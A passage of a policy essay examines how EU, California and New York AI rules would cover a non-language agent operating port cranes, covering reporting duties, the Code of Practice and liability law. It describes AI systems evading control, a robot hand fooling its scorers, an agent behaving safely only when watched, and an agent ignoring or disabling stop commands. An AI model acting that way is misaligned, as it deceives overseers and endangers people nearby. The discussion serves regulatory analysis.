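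EU technical documentation would be more useful. The European Commission requires providers to describe a model's architecture, training, testing and energy use to regulators. Providers must also tell companies that build on the model about its intended tasks, input and output formats, and similar details. A crane manufacturer would need to know how quickly the agent reacts and what it does when a sensor fails, and arguably needs this information more than a company adding a chatbot to its website does.

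The public summary of training content suits the agent as poorly as it suits a weather model, because EU legislators wanted it mainly to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. The Commission's template covers public and licensed data sets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. If the agent generated all its own training data, the developer could leave most of the form blank. A safety regulator would find a list of the machines and situations in the simulator far more useful, especially if some of the practice involved weapons or breaking into buildings, but the summary isn't meant to provide one.

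Copyright still has some relevance, because the agent learned partly by playing thousands of games that other companies may own. Its developer would need a policy on whether it had permission to use them for training. The copyright chapter of the EU's Code of Practice offers little help with this. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the chapter concentrates on web crawling, respecting instructions such as robots.txt files (which websites use to block crawlers) and preventing infringing output. The agent doesn't crawl the web, and its operation of a crane is very unlikely to reproduce a copyrighted work such as a novel.

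If the company had built every game and simulator used in training itself, its copyright policy could be a single paragraph. That is a reason to shorten the paperwork for such models, but a weak one for leaving them out of the law, because the safety duties don't depend on who owns the training data.

### Catastrophic risk without words

California and New York define catastrophic risk in almost identical terms, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of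 its developer or user.

Only some of this depends on language. Extortion and theft by false pretence usually require communication, and expert help with a weapon often consists of instructions, though a protein model could help by designing a toxin. But an agent can steal a lorry, run people over, break into a computer or escape control without using language.

A machine accident could also cause the required amount of harm. In 2024 the container ship *Dali* hit Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge, killing six people and causing well over $1 billion of damage. No AI was controlling the ship, but an AI agent that handled ships could cause an accident on that scale.

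Classifying such an accident would be harder. Murder normally requires an intention to kill or extreme recklessness, so a fatal mistake wouldn't qualify. Investigators can read a language model's messages and written reasoning for signs of what it was trying to do, although these aren't always reliable. They would have to judge the agent by its behaviour, such as whether it steered around a barrier to reach someone. The Attorney General might find it easier to argue that the agent had evaded control, since that category doesn't require a comparison with human crimes.

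The duty to report incidents raises a similar problem. Both states require a report if loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury, even to one person, but neither defines "loss of control". If the agent ignored a stop command and broke a dockworker's arm, its developer would almost certainly have to report the incident. If the agent misjudged the wind and dropped a container on him, the developer could call this an ordinary malfunction. A company that wants to avoid a dispute would report both.

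Developers must also report a model that uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception doesn't require language. In 2017 OpenAI researchers described a simulated robot hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that the people scoring it thought it had grasped the object. An agent that drove carefully only when a safety camera was running would be a more serious case. Its developer might not notice for a long time, because the agent couldn't answer questions about what it was doing.

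### How far the Code of Practice assumes text

Companies can voluntarily sign the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's duties on general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *GPAI Code of Practice* page, the chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers, while the safety and security chapter applies only to providers in the upper tier. A company that doesn't sign can show compliance by other adequate means.

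CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes four risks that signatories to the safety chapter must always consider: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Loss of control most clearly applies to the agent. Harmful manipulation mostly concerns persuasion, which would be difficult for a system that can't communicate. None of the four is a large physical accident, such as a collision between two ships. But signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public safety, so the developer should still identify that danger.

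The Code's testing rules are more often written for models that use text, though mainly in their examples. Signatories must use strong "elicitation", which means trying hard to bring out a model's full abilities so that a test doesn't underestimate them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists the Code's examples, including fine-tuning, giving the model tools, allowing it more computation during a test and prompt engineering (careful wording of instructions). Only the last clearly requires language. Some developers of language models report whether a model succeeds at least once in five attempts. A tester could just as easily give the agent five attempts at using a machine it had never seen, or let it practise for a week first.

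The same is true of the Code's suggested safeguards. Training a model to refuse requests and making its written reasoning transparent are of little use with the agent. But these are only suggestions, and the developer could instead limit the agent's speed, confine it to part of the port or fit an emergency stop that it can't reach. The Code also asks signatories to include samples from their evaluations in their reports. It accepts "trajectories", step-by-step records of what a system did, which suit a reinforcement-learning agent well.

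A bigger difficulty is finding a standard to meet. In the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories recognise that they will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art". For language models, that means drawing on several years of published safety tests and a small industry of outside evaluators. All eight models in the Future of Life Institute's comparison are language models. No established test exists for whether a general machine-control agent is likely to evade control, so its developer would have to invent one, and the Commission would have little to compare it with.

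BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, explains that signatories must send the AI Office a report on a model's systemic risks before placing the model on the market. They must also report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, and a serious cybersecurity breach within five. An agent that wrecked a port's main control system without hurting anyone could therefore trigger a report in Europe. In California and New York, the same accident probably wouldn't trigger one unless it caused more than $1 billion of damage or involved deception.

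### Law that applies outside the definitions

If the agent fell outside all three definitions, other laws would still apply. Most regulate a particular use or product, or provide for compensation after an accident.

The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems come closest to the missing duties. Providers will have to manage risks, test the system, allow for human oversight and report serious incidents. The Digital Omnibus postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as safety components in road traffic or electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices. Running a port is not a listed use. Where the rules apply, the provider may well be the company that built the agent into its product, and the provider has to consider the product's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. The agent's developer would have to give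 the provider information, but would not have to investigate everything else the agent could learn to do.

Product-safety law fills part of this gap. The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, requires manufacturers to consider hazards from machines whose behaviour changes as they learn. For consumer products such as household robots, EU law already requires a risk analysis before sale and reports of accidents. In the United States, the federal road-safety regulator requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. These rules work well for dangers specific to a machine, such as a crane dropping its load.

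Liability law covers more systems, but it applies only after harm has occurred. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, software counts as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale, which should help people injured by a robot whose behaviour changed as it learned in their home. The directive doesn't cover damage to property used only for work, so a port with a wrecked crane would have to rely on its contract or on national negligence law.

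American states have their own product liability and negligence laws, and neither kind requires a defendant's AI to use language. Latham & Watkins explain that under California's AB 316, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The victim still has to prove the rest of the case, including that the company did something wrong or sold a defective product.

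California is suing OpenAI over experimental models that the company was still testing. The suit relies on general unfair-competition and nuisance laws, which don't depend on a model's architecture. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of deceptive safety claims. A similar case against the agent's developer would be possible if the agent escaped from a test and damaged a neighbouring port.

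The lawsuit also shows why this is a poor substitute for reporting duties. In the complaint, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. The state had to use subpoenas even when investigating a famous company after a public attack. It would have had much less reason to investigate an unknown start-up whose agent had disabled its emergency stop 80 times without hurting anyone.

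Even after people were hurt, the authorities might not connect the incidents. If the agent caused a lorry crash, a crane accident and a factory injury, each report could go to a different regulator under a different manufacturer's name. Each regulator could order a repair to one product without learning that the same network operated all three.
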